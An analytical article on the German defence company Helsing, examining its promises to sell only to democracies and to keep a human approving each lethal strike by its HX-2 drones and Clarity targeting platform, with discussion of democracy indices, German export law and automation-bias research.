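# Helsing's ethics principles: human responsibility for lethal decisions and sales only to democracies

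## What is Helsing, and what has it promised?

Helsing is a German company that makes AI-based military software and weapons. Torsten Reil, Gundbert Scherf and Niklas Köhler founded it in Munich in 2021. Its best-known products are strike drones, which carry a warhead and destroy themselves by flying into the target. The German broadcaster DW reports that Helsing is supplying Ukraine with thousands of these drones at the German government's expense, and that Germany's armed forces have also given it a contract. Helsing's founders and managers have promised that the company will sell only to democracies and that people, not machines, will decide on lethal force when its systems are in use.

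The ethics statement on Helsing's website is the fullest version of those promises but also the least binding. Promises made in interviews and slogans are much firmer.

### From software to strike drones

Reil had been a games entrepreneur, and Köhler is a theoretical physicist who had published research on AI. Scherf had been a partner at the consultancy McKinsey and had worked for the German defence ministry. Ukrinform's *Combat AI from Europe* describes a press day at the Munich headquarters in July 2025. In it, Scherf says the founders were motivated by a conviction, which they held when they first met in 2020, that "Europe's democracies are under attack". Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine when the company was less than a year old.

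Prima Materia, the investment company of Spotify's founder Daniel Ek, was an early investor in Helsing. It invested €100 million in November 2021, and Ek joined the board, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify CEO Daniel Ek leads $690m+ funding round for AI drone maker*. The American venture firm General Catalyst led a €209 million round in September 2023. The Swedish arms manufacturer Saab joined that round as a strategic investor, according to an announcement by Taylor Wessing (2023), the law firm that advised General Catalyst. Prima Materia led again in June 2025, when Helsing raised €600 million.

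At first Helsing wrote software for other manufacturers' hardware, such as fighter jets, submarines and tanks. Its work in Ukraine led it to build its own hardware. It first helped automate the analysis of satellite radar images there, then looked into making artillery more accurate. But its Ukrainian partners said they most needed a strike drone that could withstand jamming and had a range of 40 to 100 kilometres, beyond the reach of ordinary artillery. The first result, the HF-1, combined Helsing's software with an aircraft from the Ukrainian manufacturer Terminal Autonomy. Helsing designed its successor, the HX-2, itself. Scherf told the journalists in Munich that AI had advanced faster than the company could fit it into older equipment, so "building our own hardware became a key part of our strategy".

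The company has since bought the aircraft maker Grob and started producing an underwater glider that listens for submarines. In September 2025 it unveiled the CA-1 Europa, an unmanned combat jet. The jet is 36 feet long and has a maximum take-off weight of four tons, according to *Defense technology startup Helsing raises $1.8B at $18B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). In November 2026 Helsing launched Clarity, a platform for processing military data. Linnemann (2026) reported the launch in *Clarity*, under a headline that translates as "Helsing is doing AI again".

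Helsing raised $1.8 billion in July 2026 at a valuation of $18 billion. It shares a German framework agreement worth up to €4.3 billion with its competitor Stark, according to Lunden (2026) in *Helsing is now Europe’s biggest defence tech startup*. Helsing did not disclose whether it makes a profit. Ek and Tom Enders, the former head of Airbus, co-chair the board.

### In the loop and on the loop

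A strike drone is also called a loitering munition, because it can circle over an area before it attacks. Both names cover drones that a soldier steers by video all the way to the target and drones that do nearly everything alone. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it.

Two arrangements keep a person involved. With a human in the loop, the system cannot attack until a person approves that particular attack. With a human on the loop, the system can attack unless a person watching it intervenes. The two can look alike in routine use, but if the operator is distracted or enemy jamming cuts the radio link, the in-the-loop weapon holds its fire and the on-the-loop weapon goes ahead. An on-the-loop weapon can therefore do everything that the definition of an autonomous weapon requires, unless an alert supervisor with a working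 connection stops it.

Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone onto its target in the last seconds of flight. A drone that finishes its approach by itself still counts as having a human in the loop if a person has already approved the attack on that target.

### The ethics page

Helsing's ethics statement is about 350 words long. In the version on its company page on 19 March 2026, the passage on customers begins, "We put particular emphasis on determining the democracies we work with." This wording implies that the customers are democracies, but Helsing does not write anywhere in the statement that it will refuse to sell to anyone else.

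Helsing's next commitment is weaker still. The company says it has "quantitative and qualitative guidelines to help us think about potential customer countries". This wording falls short of a binding rule, and Helsing does not publish the guidelines. The page has no list of approved or excluded countries, no criteria and no threshold. Helsing says only that the decisions are often straightforward and sometimes need "further context and information". Contrary Research's profile of the company for investors is more concrete. It reports that Helsing at first used the Democracy Index, a yearly rating of countries by how democratic they are, and that the founders have the final say.

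Helsing also writes that its internal ethics processes "must be transparent and standardised", so that there is accountability "both at the time and historically". This commitment would be useful if it meant that Helsing treats similar countries alike and keeps records that someone can check years later. But the statement does not specify who may see these processes, and it mentions no outside reviewer and no consequence for a decision that breaks the guidelines.

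Helsing also holds regular ethics workshops, where staff practise on particular cases and weigh trade-offs, and it says that it encourages critical questions from employees and applicants. This may well influence how engineers work, but it gives them no stated power to stop a sale or a product.

The statement says the technology should be "understandable, transparent and auditable", but again does not say who would audit it. Because the sentence is about giving democracies control, the auditor would probably be the customer's government, not the public. The rigour of such an audit is a current issue for Helsing. In a German white paper on assurance, which means gathering evidence that a system works as it should, the company complains that existing procedures do not suit software and hold back development. It accepts that assurance must still be based on evidence, but wants a process that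 keeps up with rapid updates in the field.

Helsing calls the topic of keeping a human in the loop "well established" and then points out a weakness in it. How well a person scrutinises an AI system depends on "cognitive load, perceived reliability of the AI, fatigue and UX design" (the layout of the screens and controls). An operator with a dozen video feeds has little attention for each, and one who has seen the software get fifty targets right will look less closely at the fifty-first. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. It means that a person can sit in the loop, press the button every time and add almost nothing. Helsing deserves credit for raising this unprompted, since most promises of human control omit it.

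Helsing describes the problem but makes no specific commitment about it. Its ethics statement contains no minimum time for a decision, no limit on how many drones one person may supervise, and no sentence reserving lethal decisions to people. Helsing says only that it builds solutions "on a daily basis". The statement also doesn't bind the company to any outside standard. A team that joined from a firm called Design AI wrote on Helsing's blog that Helsing follows European ethical standards and NATO's principles for AI, but the ethics statement refers to neither. It mentions international guidelines only as something Helsing can contribute to.

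The ethics text on Helsing's company page was word for word the same in March 2026 as in September 2025. Only the introduction above it changed. In 2025 the company described itself as improving existing hardware, and by March 2026 it had added that it also deploys its own. By then it had been making strike drones for more than a year.

The home page has changed more. In May 2025 it had "Protecting our democracies" across the top and said that Helsing provided its products "to democracies so that they can deter and protect". On 30 September 2026 it no longer described its customers as democracies and said instead that Helsing partners with "governments and industry" (Helsing, 2026). Where the older page had a sentence beginning "As democracies, we have a special responsibility", the newer one has "We are aware of our special responsibility". The newer page still mentions democratic values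 in its paragraph for job applicants.

The new wording on Helsing's home page is not good evidence of a new sales policy. Companies often rewrite their home pages, and in June 2026 Helsing still gave its mission as "artificial intelligence to protect our democracies" (in German) in its entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026). But if the new wording is only marketing, then one of the clearest statements on customers that Helsing had published under its own name, the old wording, was only marketing too.

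### Firmer words elsewhere

Helsing's unqualified promise about its customers dates from its first year. Munich Startup's *Helsing*, a report on Ek's investment, says the company claims to sell "exclusively to liberal democracies". The ethics page does not include the word "exclusively". The World Economic Forum's *Helsing*, an early company profile, uses the phrase "information advantage for democratic governments", which describes customers without excluding any others. The wording in the company's own recent press releases varies. In February 2026 Helsing wrote that it wanted to strengthen "the security of Western democracies". In July, announcing the new funding, it wrote of a "growing number of partner nations", which could include any state that signs a contract with it.

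Helsing's statements about human control vary more widely. When it unveiled the HX-2, Helsing (2024) quoted Scherf as saying that the drone provides autonomy "while retaining full human control and oversight". Scherf later went further, in remarks reported by the regional news site osna.fm: "No machine in our system makes any decision." Scherf presumably meant the decision to attack, because the statement cannot be literally true. Software that classifies an object as a tank, or corrects a drone's course in the last seconds, is making decisions of a kind.

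Simon Brünjes, who runs Helsing's drone business, gave a more exact and more conditional answer at the press day in 2025. Asked whether a drone that had lost its signal could find and strike a target alone, he told Ukrinform that it was technically possible, but that Helsing was "not implementing that feature for Ukrainian forces at this time". His refusal covered only Ukrainian forces, and only at the time he spoke. Resilience Media's *The Long Read* (2025), on the same event, reports that Brünjes added that a full-scale war with Russia or China would be a different question, since a side that holds back might lose to one that does not.

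Published accounts of the HX-2 differ on whether its operator is in the loop or on the loop. Calibre Defence reports that Helsing leaves the attack decision to people for ethical reasons and links this to Western armies' demand for a human in the loop. UAS Vision's *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status* reports that the company views the drone as a weapon with an operator on the loop. Meta-Defense (2025) writes "in or on the loop", apparently treating the difference as unimportant. Trade journalists may be using the terms loosely, and Helsing's ethics page gives them no clear wording to follow.

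### Why democracies should build these weapons

Under the heading "Our opportunity", Helsing says it makes such weapons because open societies that care about ethics "cannot leave the development of advanced defence technologies to third parties". It argues roughly that democracies must be able to deter attackers, and that deterrence increasingly requires AI. Helsing also reasons that developing AI weapons involves ethical choices, so a country that wants to control the trade-offs must have the technology built at home rather than accept the choices others make.

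Helsing made such a choice with its HX-2 drone. It programmed the drone to break off and fly back to where it last had a signal if it loses contact before a person has approved the attack, although another manufacturer could have programmed it to carry on.

Scherf complains that the European debate dwells on risk, and says that restraint without the ability to act is "nothing more than weakness". Köhler and Reil argue that private companies now hold the money and computing power for advanced AI research, and that if Europe spreads its resources over many small firms, an American competitor with ten or a thousand times as much will eventually wipe them out. Reil puts the cost of competing at "a couple of billion" and thinks Europe will never catch up if it waits five to seven years. Helsing's founders have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it could still be true.

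The link between building a weapon and controlling its ethics is stronger for software than for older arms. An army can inspect a shell on delivery, but software can keep changing afterwards. Brünjes says conditions on the Ukrainian front change about every two weeks and Helsing has to adapt to them, so whoever writes the updates keeps some control over how the weapon behaves. However, a government could demand access to the code and a veto over updates from any supplier, foreign or domestic.

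It is also unclear who the "third parties" are. If Helsing means autocracies, hardly any European government would have bought strike drones from them anyway. If it means American companies, the argument is now about European independence rather than democracy, since the United States is also a democracy. Helsing's recent statements suggest it means the second. When it announced a warhead deal with the French-based explosives maker Eurenco in June 2026, Helsing promised French customers a weapon that does not depend on "suppliers outside Europe" and did not mention democracy. Independence may be a good reason to buy from Helsing, but it has little to do with how carefully a weapon is used.

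A harder problem is that the argument puts democracies in control, but Helsing is a company. Helsing writes on its ethics page that it wants to "give sovereign democracies control over the ethical decisions and trade-offs involved". If an elected government decides that its drones may attack without a person's approval, that principle leaves the choice to the government. A flat company rule against it would take back the control that Helsing says it wants to give, which may be why the page contains no such rule. But Brünjes told the journalists in Munich that Helsing itself had decided, from its own moral perspective, not to support full autonomy. The two positions conflict if a customer asks for more autonomy than Helsing's managers are willing to supply.

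## Which countries does Helsing count as democracies?

The most useful account of how Helsing chooses its customers is Reil's interview on the 20VC podcast, *Torsten Reil, Helsing Founder* (December 2024). Helsing starts from a country's place in the Democracy Index, then debates the countries whose status is unclear from the index.

### How Helsing chooses

According to Recall's *Torsten Reil, Helsing Founder* (2024), a machine-made summary of the episode, Reil said that countries at either end of the index are easy cases and that the ones in the middle take more thought. Video Highlight's *Torsten Reil, Helsing Founder*, another automatic summary, gives North Korea and China as his examples of countries ruled out as customers.

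Helsing weighs other factors for countries in the middle of the table. Recall lists changes of government, participation in democratic alliances and the possible effect on democracies. Staff discuss these cases in the company's ethics workshops. Reil wants everyone to understand a decision, even if some still disagree with it. He also said that a defence company has to go beyond static export laws and form its own view.

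According to Contrary Research, Helsing found that the index did not deal with the "gray zone" of countries that are only arguably democracies, or cover how a country behaves in war. Only Contrary Research says that the founders make the final decision, as neither podcast summary mentions who does. In Recall's summary, the index is still the starting point in late 2024, so Helsing probably kept it and added other considerations.

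Conduct in war also matters, because a country can hold fair elections and still bomb civilians abroad, and its democracy score may not change. This came up briefly on the podcast with the example of Israel, about which world opinion shifted after the events in Gaza. The summaries don't make clear whether Reil or his host brought up Israel, and they record no decision about selling there.

### What the index measures

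The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a research company in the same group as *The Economist*, compiles the index. The latest edition, *Democracy Index 2025* (2026), covers 167 countries and territories. EIU asks 60 questions about each country: 12 on elections and pluralism, 14 on how well the government functions, 9 on political participation, 8 on political culture and 17 on civil liberties. Experts answer most of the questions, and opinion surveys supply the rest.

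Each answer earns 0, 0.5 or 1 point. EIU adds up the points in a category, multiplies by ten and divides by the number of questions, so a country with 9 points out of 12 for its elections gets 7.5. It takes points off for failures on a few crucial questions, such as whether elections are free and fair. The overall score is the simple average of the five categories. Countries with 8 or more are "full democracies" and those from 6 up to 8 are "flawed democracies". Those from 4 up to 6 are "hybrid regimes", which hold elections but often rig them or harass the opposition, and those below 4 are "authoritarian".

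A single answer can move a country across one of these lines. Half a point on one of the nine participation questions changes the overall score by 0.5 × 10 ÷ 9 ÷ 5, or about 0.11. Romania moved from hybrid regime to flawed democracy in 2025 when its score rose by 0.12, from 5.99 to 6.11, which EIU attributes to strong turnout in two elections. Moldova fell from flawed democracy to hybrid regime the same year. Reinvantage's *Counting votes, missing values* (2026) gives its score in the previous edition as 6.04. Romania belongs to the EU and NATO, so an arms company that followed the line strictly would have refused to sell to a NATO ally one year and agreed to the next.

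### Trying out a cut-off of six

A senior partner at McKinsey, Scherf's former employer, told Canada's parliament that the firm does no work with defence agencies in countries "that fall below six on the EIU democracy index", according to openparliament.ca. There is no sign that Helsing copied this rule, but it is a natural one to try because six is the EIU's cutoff for a democracy.

Germany and Japan pass easily because both are full democracies. Germany's score did not change in 2025, and Japan's rose from 8.48 to 8.85. Israel, the only flawed democracy in the Middle East and North Africa, also passes. Hungary is also a flawed democracy and passes despite years of complaints about how its government treats courts and the media.

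Ukraine fails by a wide margin. Its score fell from 5.06 to 4.90 in the 2024 edition, Babel's *Only 6.6% of humanity lives in full democracy* reports, and EIU records another significant fall in 2025. Babel's reasons for the 2024 score include power concentrated in the president's office, a smaller role for parliament, media and opposition, and cancelled elections. EIU's experts acknowledged that Ukraine could not organise free and fair elections at the time.

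A company with McKinsey's rule could therefore not have worked for Ukraine, where Helsing's drones are used in combat. Contrary Research lists Ukraine as a Helsing customer, although Germany pays for many of the drones. Even if Germany counted as the real customer, a rule based on who pays would matter little ethically if someone else flies the weapon.

Ukraine's case is a good argument against relying on a number alone. Ukraine stopped holding elections because Russia invaded it, and a supplier that stopped supplying it for that reason would be penalising a country for being attacked. Reil's additional considerations, especially the effect on other democracies, support supplying Ukraine. But a seller could use the same argument for almost any government threatened by Russia or China, by saying that arming it helps democracies. Since Helsing does not publish its reasoning, outsiders cannot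 tell whether it makes an exception on principle or for the revenue.

### Other indices draw the line elsewhere

Using a different index would also change the list of customers. *Democracy Report 2026*, from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, sorts countries into liberal democracies, electoral democracies, electoral autocracies and closed autocracies. An electoral autocracy holds elections that fall short of the standard for a democracy.

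V-Dem and EIU both count Japan and Israel as democracies, although V-Dem downgraded Israel from liberal to electoral democracy in 2023. They disagree about Hungary, which V-Dem counts as an electoral autocracy. Both ratings describe 2025, before Hungary's April 2026 election.

Neither EIU's index nor V-Dem's is consistently stricter. India scores 6.96 with EIU and would pass a cut-off of six, but V-Dem calls it an electoral autocracy. Nepal scores 4.01 with EIU after a year of unrest and a government that the army helped to install, yet V-Dem still counts it as an electoral democracy. The choice of index could therefore determine which of the two countries an arms company sells to.

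The V-Dem Institute's best estimate is that the world has 87 democracies, but it says the number could be anywhere from 74 to 95 because 21 countries are too close to the line to classify with confidence. V-Dem and EIU also disagree on the trend. Semafor contrasted EIU's finding that nearly 75% of countries held steady or improved with V-Dem's view that the world has lost almost all the democratic gains of the past 50 years.

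The choice of index doesn't matter for most of Helsing's likely customers. Reinvantage notes that Estonia ranked second in the world with V-Dem, joint 12th with Freedom House and joint 21st with EIU, and nobody would refuse to sell to Estonia because of those differences. The choice does matter for large buyers such as India, where a company would lose the most money by refusing a sale.

### The customers so far

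Contrary Research names Germany, Ukraine and Estonia as customers. It lists Helsing's deliveries for Ukraine as an order of 4,000 HF-1 drones, followed by 6,000 HX-2s. Estonia scored 8.07 in the 2025 index, so of the three, only counting Ukraine as a democracy needs justifying.

In 2026 Helsing began to look outside Europe. Japan's army started field trials of the HX-2, due to run until the end of September, according to *Europe's defence-AI champion Helsing is using Rakuten to break into Japan's arms market* (Stanciuc, 2026). Helsing enlisted Rakuten, a Japanese group better known for online shopping and mobile phones, to help broker a sale. Japan had eased its arms procurement rules earlier in the year and is rearming because of China.

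Japan clearly meets the democracy rule. Selling there fits less well with the goal Reil gave on the podcast, which was making Europe safer, with everything else as a means to that end. One can connect the two, since Reil said that he and his co-founders had expected a Chinese invasion of Taiwan from the start. But a company that sells to Asian democracies will face more borderline cases than one that sells only to northern Europe. EIU scores Indonesia, the Philippines and Thailand above six, but V-Dem classifies all three as electoral autocracies, Indonesia only narrowly.

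Helsing is not publicly known to have turned away a country that wanted to buy. It may have done so privately, since companies rarely announce refusals. Reil's two examples of excluded countries, North Korea and China, prove very little because European embargoes already prevent a German company from selling them strike drones. A refusal of a contract Helsing could legally have signed would be much better evidence that the rule affects its sales.

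### The musicians' protests

The sharpest public argument about Helsing's customers came from musicians. After Ek's investment company led the June 2025 funding round, the American band Deerhoof announced that it was leaving Spotify. The Australian band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard followed in July, and in September the British group Massive Attack asked its label to remove its songs from the service. The musicians objected to Ek investing money from their streams in AI weapons. Some online critics also linked Helsing to the war in Gaza.

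Helsing replied that its technology was not in use in any war zone other than Ukraine. It said it supplied European countries, for deterrence and for defence against Russia. No public evidence contradicts this or shows that Israel is a customer.

In that reply, though, Helsing only stated where the technology was at the time and did not rule out any future customer. Less than a year later Japan was testing the HX-2, so describing the business as purely European was becoming outdated. Helsing could have answered that it would not sell to a country fighting as Israel was fighting in Gaza, or that Israel is a democracy and therefore eligible. Either answer would have shown how it applies the conduct-in-war criterion.

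Many of the musicians would presumably have objected to AI weapons even for a democracy like Norway. They object to making the weapons at all, and a rule about who can buy them doesn't address that. It would therefore be unfair to treat the protests as mainly a dispute about which countries are democratic.

### When a customer changes

A country that passes every test when it signs a contract can fail one a few years later. According to Video Highlight's summary, Reil acknowledged on the podcast that rankings change with governments and that an acceptable customer may become a problematic one. Neither summary covers what Helsing would do in that case.

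Helsing could refuse new orders, but the buyer would keep the drones it already had. Helsing could also stop their software updates, which would gradually make them less useful. Whether its contracts allow this is not public. A government buying weapons for a war would be reckless to accept a clause allowing it without objecting, and the clause would conflict with Helsing's sales pitch about independence.

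Democratic decline in the United States is a more realistic worry than a sudden coup in Berlin. The US score fell to 7.65 in 2025, and the V-Dem Institute removed the country from its list of liberal democracies for the first time in over 50 years. It is still a democracy by both measures. But its decline shows that even NATO's founding members can become less democratic, and Helsing would miss most such changes if it applied its rule only at the time of sale. No known Helsing customer has so far stopped being a democracy after buying, though Ukraine's score was already below six.

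### Resale and partners' exports

A customer might also pass the weapons on. No one is known to have resold a Helsing drone to a country that Helsing would have refused. The main safeguard is legal. Germany normally requires foreign recipients of weapons to promise not to re-export them without German consent. The promise is less effective against a dishonest government than against an honest one that changes its plans.

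Helsing's software is harder to control when it is inside other companies' aircraft, because Helsing may not be the seller. Saab owns 5% of Helsing and is integrating Helsing's AI into the Gripen E fighter, according to Contrary Research. Börsen-Zeitung's *AI for warfare pushes ESG to one side* reports that Helsing and Saab are also to modernise the Eurofighter's electronics. That contract is for the German air force, so it raises no difficulty under the principle of selling only to democracies.

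But both aircraft are exported. Saab has sold the Gripen E to Brazil and Thailand. EIU classes Thailand as a flawed democracy, while V-Dem classes it as an electoral autocracy. The Eurofighter's foreign buyers include Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait and Oman, all of which EIU classes as authoritarian or hybrid regimes. If Helsing's software became part of the standard aircraft, it would reach governments Helsing says it would never sell to.

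There is no public evidence that this has happened. Manufacturers often deliver export aircraft with different electronics, and Helsing could require this in its contracts with Saab and the Eurofighter companies, but it has not said publicly whether it does. Read literally, its promise covers only its own customers, so a sale to Saab satisfies it whoever Saab then sells the aircraft to. A company that took the purpose of the promise seriously would apply it to the aircraft's final user too.

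### What German export law already does

Helsing needs a government licence for each weapons sale it exports from Germany, even if its founders approve of the customer. Weapons of war come under the War Weapons Control Act, which also requires permission to make or transport them and gives the manufacturer no right to receive it. A separate foreign trade law covers military goods more broadly, including components, software and technical data. The Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control handles the applications, and sensitive ones go to the Federal Security Council, a committee of ministers that meets in secret with the chancellor as chair.

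Export controls also cover components, which matters for a company like Helsing. The German firm Renk, for example, has long held export permits for spare parts used in Israel's Merkava tanks (Verfassungsblog, 2025).

Officials assess applications against eight criteria agreed by EU states. These include respect for human rights and the laws of war in the destination country, and the risks that the goods will worsen a regional conflict or end up with someone else. Germany places few restrictions on sales to EU and NATO members and a few countries it treats the same way, including Japan. Its stated policy for all other countries is restrictive, with exceptions for special foreign and security interests.

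Democracy is not one of the eight criteria, and the exceptions are large. In January 2024 the German government said it would no longer block a British sale of Eurofighters to Saudi Arabia, having decided that the kingdom was useful to Israel's security. Helsing's rule could be stricter than the government's. If Helsing really sells only to democracies, it gives up rich customers in the Gulf whom the government might well allow it to supply.

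Under export law, a government can respond to a country's conduct in war even if the country's democracy rating does not change. In August 2025 Germany stopped approving exports of weapons that Israel could use in Gaza, and it lifted the restriction in November. Israel's rating on the index remained "flawed democracy" throughout. A company that looked only at this rating would have had no reason to pause sales, but one using Helsing's less formal criterion might have.

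A Helsing subsidiary that exports from another country needs a licence from that country, not from Germany, but the founders' rule is supposed to apply to the whole group. The rule could therefore make up for differences between national laws, if the founders apply it even when a less strict government has already approved the sale.

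## Who decides to strike when Helsing's systems are used?

A soldier approves each attack by an HX-2, Helsing's current strike drone. Software flies the drone, finds the target and steers the final dive. Clarity, the data platform Helsing launched in November 2026, is used earlier, when armies choose their targets. Helsing says a person must also approve each of these targets before the information goes to a weapon. Whether these people really make the decision depends on how much they can see, how long they have and how many approvals they give in a day.

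### An HX-2 attack from start to finish

Köhler described the attack sequence at a press briefing, which the German trade site hartpunkt reported and UAS Vision reprinted. An attack starts with a target report, which contains coordinates and a short description such as "main battle tank in position". Any reconnaissance aircraft can find the target. An operator then gives the launch command. In DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), a Ukrainian crew near Pokrovsk waits several hours for its launch order, so people have usually made more than one decision before the drone is launched.

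The HX-2 then flies to the area by itself. It compares images from a camera on its underside with a stored map, so it can navigate when the enemy jams satellite signals. When it arrives, it searches for the reported target. According to Calibre Defence, its recognition software classifies objects in the camera picture and checks them against the context. After the operator looks at what the drone has found and confirms that it is the right target, the drone attacks without further help.

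Köhler says the last three seconds determine whether the drone hits. During that time it corrects for wind, its own speed and any movement of the target. At its top diving speed of 220 km/h it covers about 180 metres in those three seconds, so no operator could usefully intervene that late.

The operator decides whether the object shown is the right target and whether to attack it. The software selects which object to show and plans how to reach it. It therefore plays a considerable part in choosing the target, because an operator who sees only the drone's candidate may know nothing about the objects it passed over.

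The Ukrainian pilot whom DW interviewed, call sign Black, gives the software a slightly larger role than Köhler does. Black says the crew normally flies to targets that reconnaissance pilots point out, but that the HX-2 can identify targets independently. The drone cannot tell whether a target is already destroyed, so the operator has to notice that and anything else the recognition software doesn't look for, such as nearby civilians.

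In the sequence UAS Vision describes, the drone waits for a person's confirmation before attacking, which puts a human in the loop. UAS Vision calls the operator "on the loop" even though this doesn't fit that sequence. The term probably refers to the flight, since nobody pilots the drone on its way to the target.

Köhler hopes the software will learn to find a tank's weakest point and choose its angle of approach accordingly. He also suggested that a drone blinded by a smoke grenade in its final approach could wait for the smoke to clear and attack again. Helsing would have to decide whether the drone needs permission again before the second attempt. The operator would have confirmed the target before the smoke, and since then the crew might have climbed out or an ambulance might have arrived.

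### When the radio link fails

Published accounts seem to conflict on what an HX-2 does without a radio signal. According to Resilience Media, Brünjes said that it turns back and that a person must then decide again. But Euromaidan Press' *NATO allies test German AI drone as Ukraine already destroys Russian equipment* says that a drone without radio contact "still hits what it was aimed at". Calibre Defence also reports that terminal guidance works when the data link fails.

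The accounts describe different moments. Ukrinform, whose correspondent attended the same press day as Resilience Media's, reports both. If the link fails before the operator has approved the attack, the drone turns back. If it fails after the operator has identified the target, locked the drone onto it and authorised the strike, the drone can finish the attack alone. The second case is the correspondent's summary, not a quotation from Brünjes, but it fits Calibre Defence's account. It also makes technical sense, since terminal guidance would do little against jamming if the drone turned back whenever the signal dropped.

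Helsing's advertising at the launch went further, saying that the drone can "search for, re-identify and engage targets even without a signal", according to Wccftech's *Helsing Claims Its HX-2 AI Drones Would Deter A Land Invasion*. Rozouvan, in *Helsing to mass-produce AI-enabled HX-2 UAV in UK*, took similar information to mean that an HX-2 with a broken link could still carry out the whole sequence. A drone that did this would be an autonomous weapon. New Atlas' *Munitions carrying HX-2 "x-wing" AI strike drone* reports Helsing's qualification that a human stays in control of "critical decisions", and Brünjes later made clear that these include approving a strike. But he also said that the drone could technically strike without approval. Helsing's requirement for human approval is therefore a software choice that an update could reverse.

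The rule has a military drawback, because lost links are common. In January 2026, RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's military rejects German Helsing drones over critical flaw*, relaying a Bloomberg report, said that jamming near the front had repeatedly disrupted communication with Helsing's drones. If an HX-2 loses its link before a strike is approved, the rule requires it to turn around, even if a Russian tank is directly below it.

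A strike can also go wrong after the operator approves it. Once the operator has confirmed the target and the link is lost, nobody can call the drone off, even if a civilian car pulls up beside the tank. This risk is small if the operator confirms a few seconds before impact, but much greater if the drone still has a minute to fly. None of these accounts gives the time between confirmation and impact.

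### How Clarity nominates targets

Clarity combines sensor feeds, public sources, written reports and data from the systems a military unit already uses. *Helsing Clarity aims to ‘connect what is seen to what is struck’* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes hundreds of AI agents, programs that each carry out a specialised task, working in parallel on the same evidence. The agents look for enemy equipment and positions and show them to an operator. Clarity then prepares the information a weapon needs to attack these targets.

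According to Helsing, Clarity puts a target forward only if confidence in the assessment is high, several independent sources support it and an operator agrees. The operator reviews the evidence, selects each object to attack and authorises every transfer to a weapon. Clarity records each decision with the name of the person who made it.

These conditions are sensible, but a lot depends on details that Helsing has not announced, such as how high "high confidence" is. Independent sources can also be wrong in the same way. For example, an inflatable decoy may look like a tank in both satellite and drone images.

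The named record would let investigators find out who approved a bad strike, and people may take more care over a decision that has their name on it. Linnemann asks how much responsibility then falls on the operator. It could be more than is fair if hundreds of agents assembled the case for an attack and the operator had one minute to check it. The log would then contain the name of the person who knew least about how the case was made. A record of what was on the operator's screen, and for how long, would be at least as useful as the name.

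Clarity can connect to weapons from any manufacturer, and its approval step matters more for some weapons than for others. An HX-2's operator still has to confirm the target when the drone arrives, but if Clarity sends the target to an artillery battery, nobody looks at it again before the shell lands.

EconoTimes' *Helsing Launches Battlefield AI Platform With Human Review of Targets* (2026) reports that Helsing named no military customers and gave no date for Clarity's entry into service. A subheading in Stenlund's *Helsing utmanar Palantir med nytt militärsystem* (2026) says that Ukraine has been a testing ground, and The Munich Eye's *Helsing unveils AI platform for military real-time analysis* cites unnamed reports of a trial by the German armed forces. No user has yet publicly described how the approvals work in practice. The number of approvals could be large, since EconoTimes notes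 that DELTA, the Ukrainian military's own system, supports attacks on more than 2,000 enemy targets a day.

### What Helsing's managers say about autonomy

Brünjes gave the company's fullest explanation of its position at the July 2025 press day, in what Resilience Media calls a heated discussion. He said that Helsing's drones require a person to sign off an attack, even though this adds time between finding a target and striking it, and that Helsing could remove the person but had chosen not to on moral grounds. He had seen targets near the front that were close to Ukrainian kindergartens and civilian traffic, and said that in such places he wanted "a human being making the decision and not the machine". He told Ukrinform that the drones were operating on Ukrainian territory and that there was "a fine moral line" to observe.

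He then treated a full-scale war with Russia or China as a different question. Resilience Media paraphrased him as saying that democracies should be aware of the ethical questions but cannot lose a war because of them.

This is more candid than most companies' statements, and the argument is serious, since many civilians would also die if Russia won a war. But it makes the promise weakest in the war the HX-2 is meant for. When Helsing unveiled the drone, it quoted Köhler as saying that large numbers of them along a border could act as a "counter invasion shield". The company's team has heard in briefings that the German army would use up to 2,000 autonomous systems a day in a full-scale war with Russia. Each would need approval over a radio link that Russia was trying to jam, so there would be strong pressure to drop the requirement. Yet Brünjes's reason for requiring approval would still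 apply, because Estonia and Lithuania also have kindergartens.

Scherf's denial is broader. "We do not build autonomous killer machines", he told *Der Spiegel*, as translated in osna.fm's *Helsing Founder Urges Entirely European Defense on NATO’s East Front*. He said that AI only automates reconnaissance, so soldiers no longer have to study every image and can make better-informed decisions. He also said that better reconnaissance makes strikes more precise, whereas traditional artillery fires "blind".

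The comparison with artillery is fair, since a gunner cannot recall a shell. But the claim about reconnaissance is wrong even for the HX-2, whose software also flies the attack. It is even less accurate for Centaur, the AI pilot that Helsing developed with Saab. In test flights over the Baltic Sea in 2025, a pilot switched Centaur on in a Gripen E fighter and then did not intervene. Ukrinform reports that the AI made all the decisions about manoeuvres and engaging the target, which was another Gripen with a human pilot. The trial shows that Helsing develops software able to make such decisions, though not that it would sell Centaur for use without supervision.

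Reil told Resilience Media that Europe needs to control "what degree of autonomy are we prepared to accept", but he did not name a degree.

### Does approval amount to responsibility?

An operator who presses a button is formally responsible for the strike, but that responsibility means little unless the operator can notice when the software is wrong. Experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that operators can do this.

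The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next forty were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of mammograms rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

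The AI was simulated, and the review warns against applying the figures directly to practice. Still, these were professionals doing the job they had trained for, and ten good suggestions, which a drone operator might see in the first week, were enough to make most of them miss errors they would normally have caught.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two experiments closer to the subject. Participants in a simulation first identified targets as enemies or civilians. A robot then gave them a random opinion, and they could keep or reverse their answer. Their accuracy fell by about 20% in both experiments.

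More encouragingly, participants were less willing to reverse their answer when they had identified someone as a civilian than when they had identified an enemy. Bad advice may therefore be more likely to lead people to call off a strike than to carry one out. But the HX-2's operator has a target report that already identifies the object as a tank, and a signal from the drone that it has found it, so the operator may never form an independent view that could lead them to reject the machine's identification.

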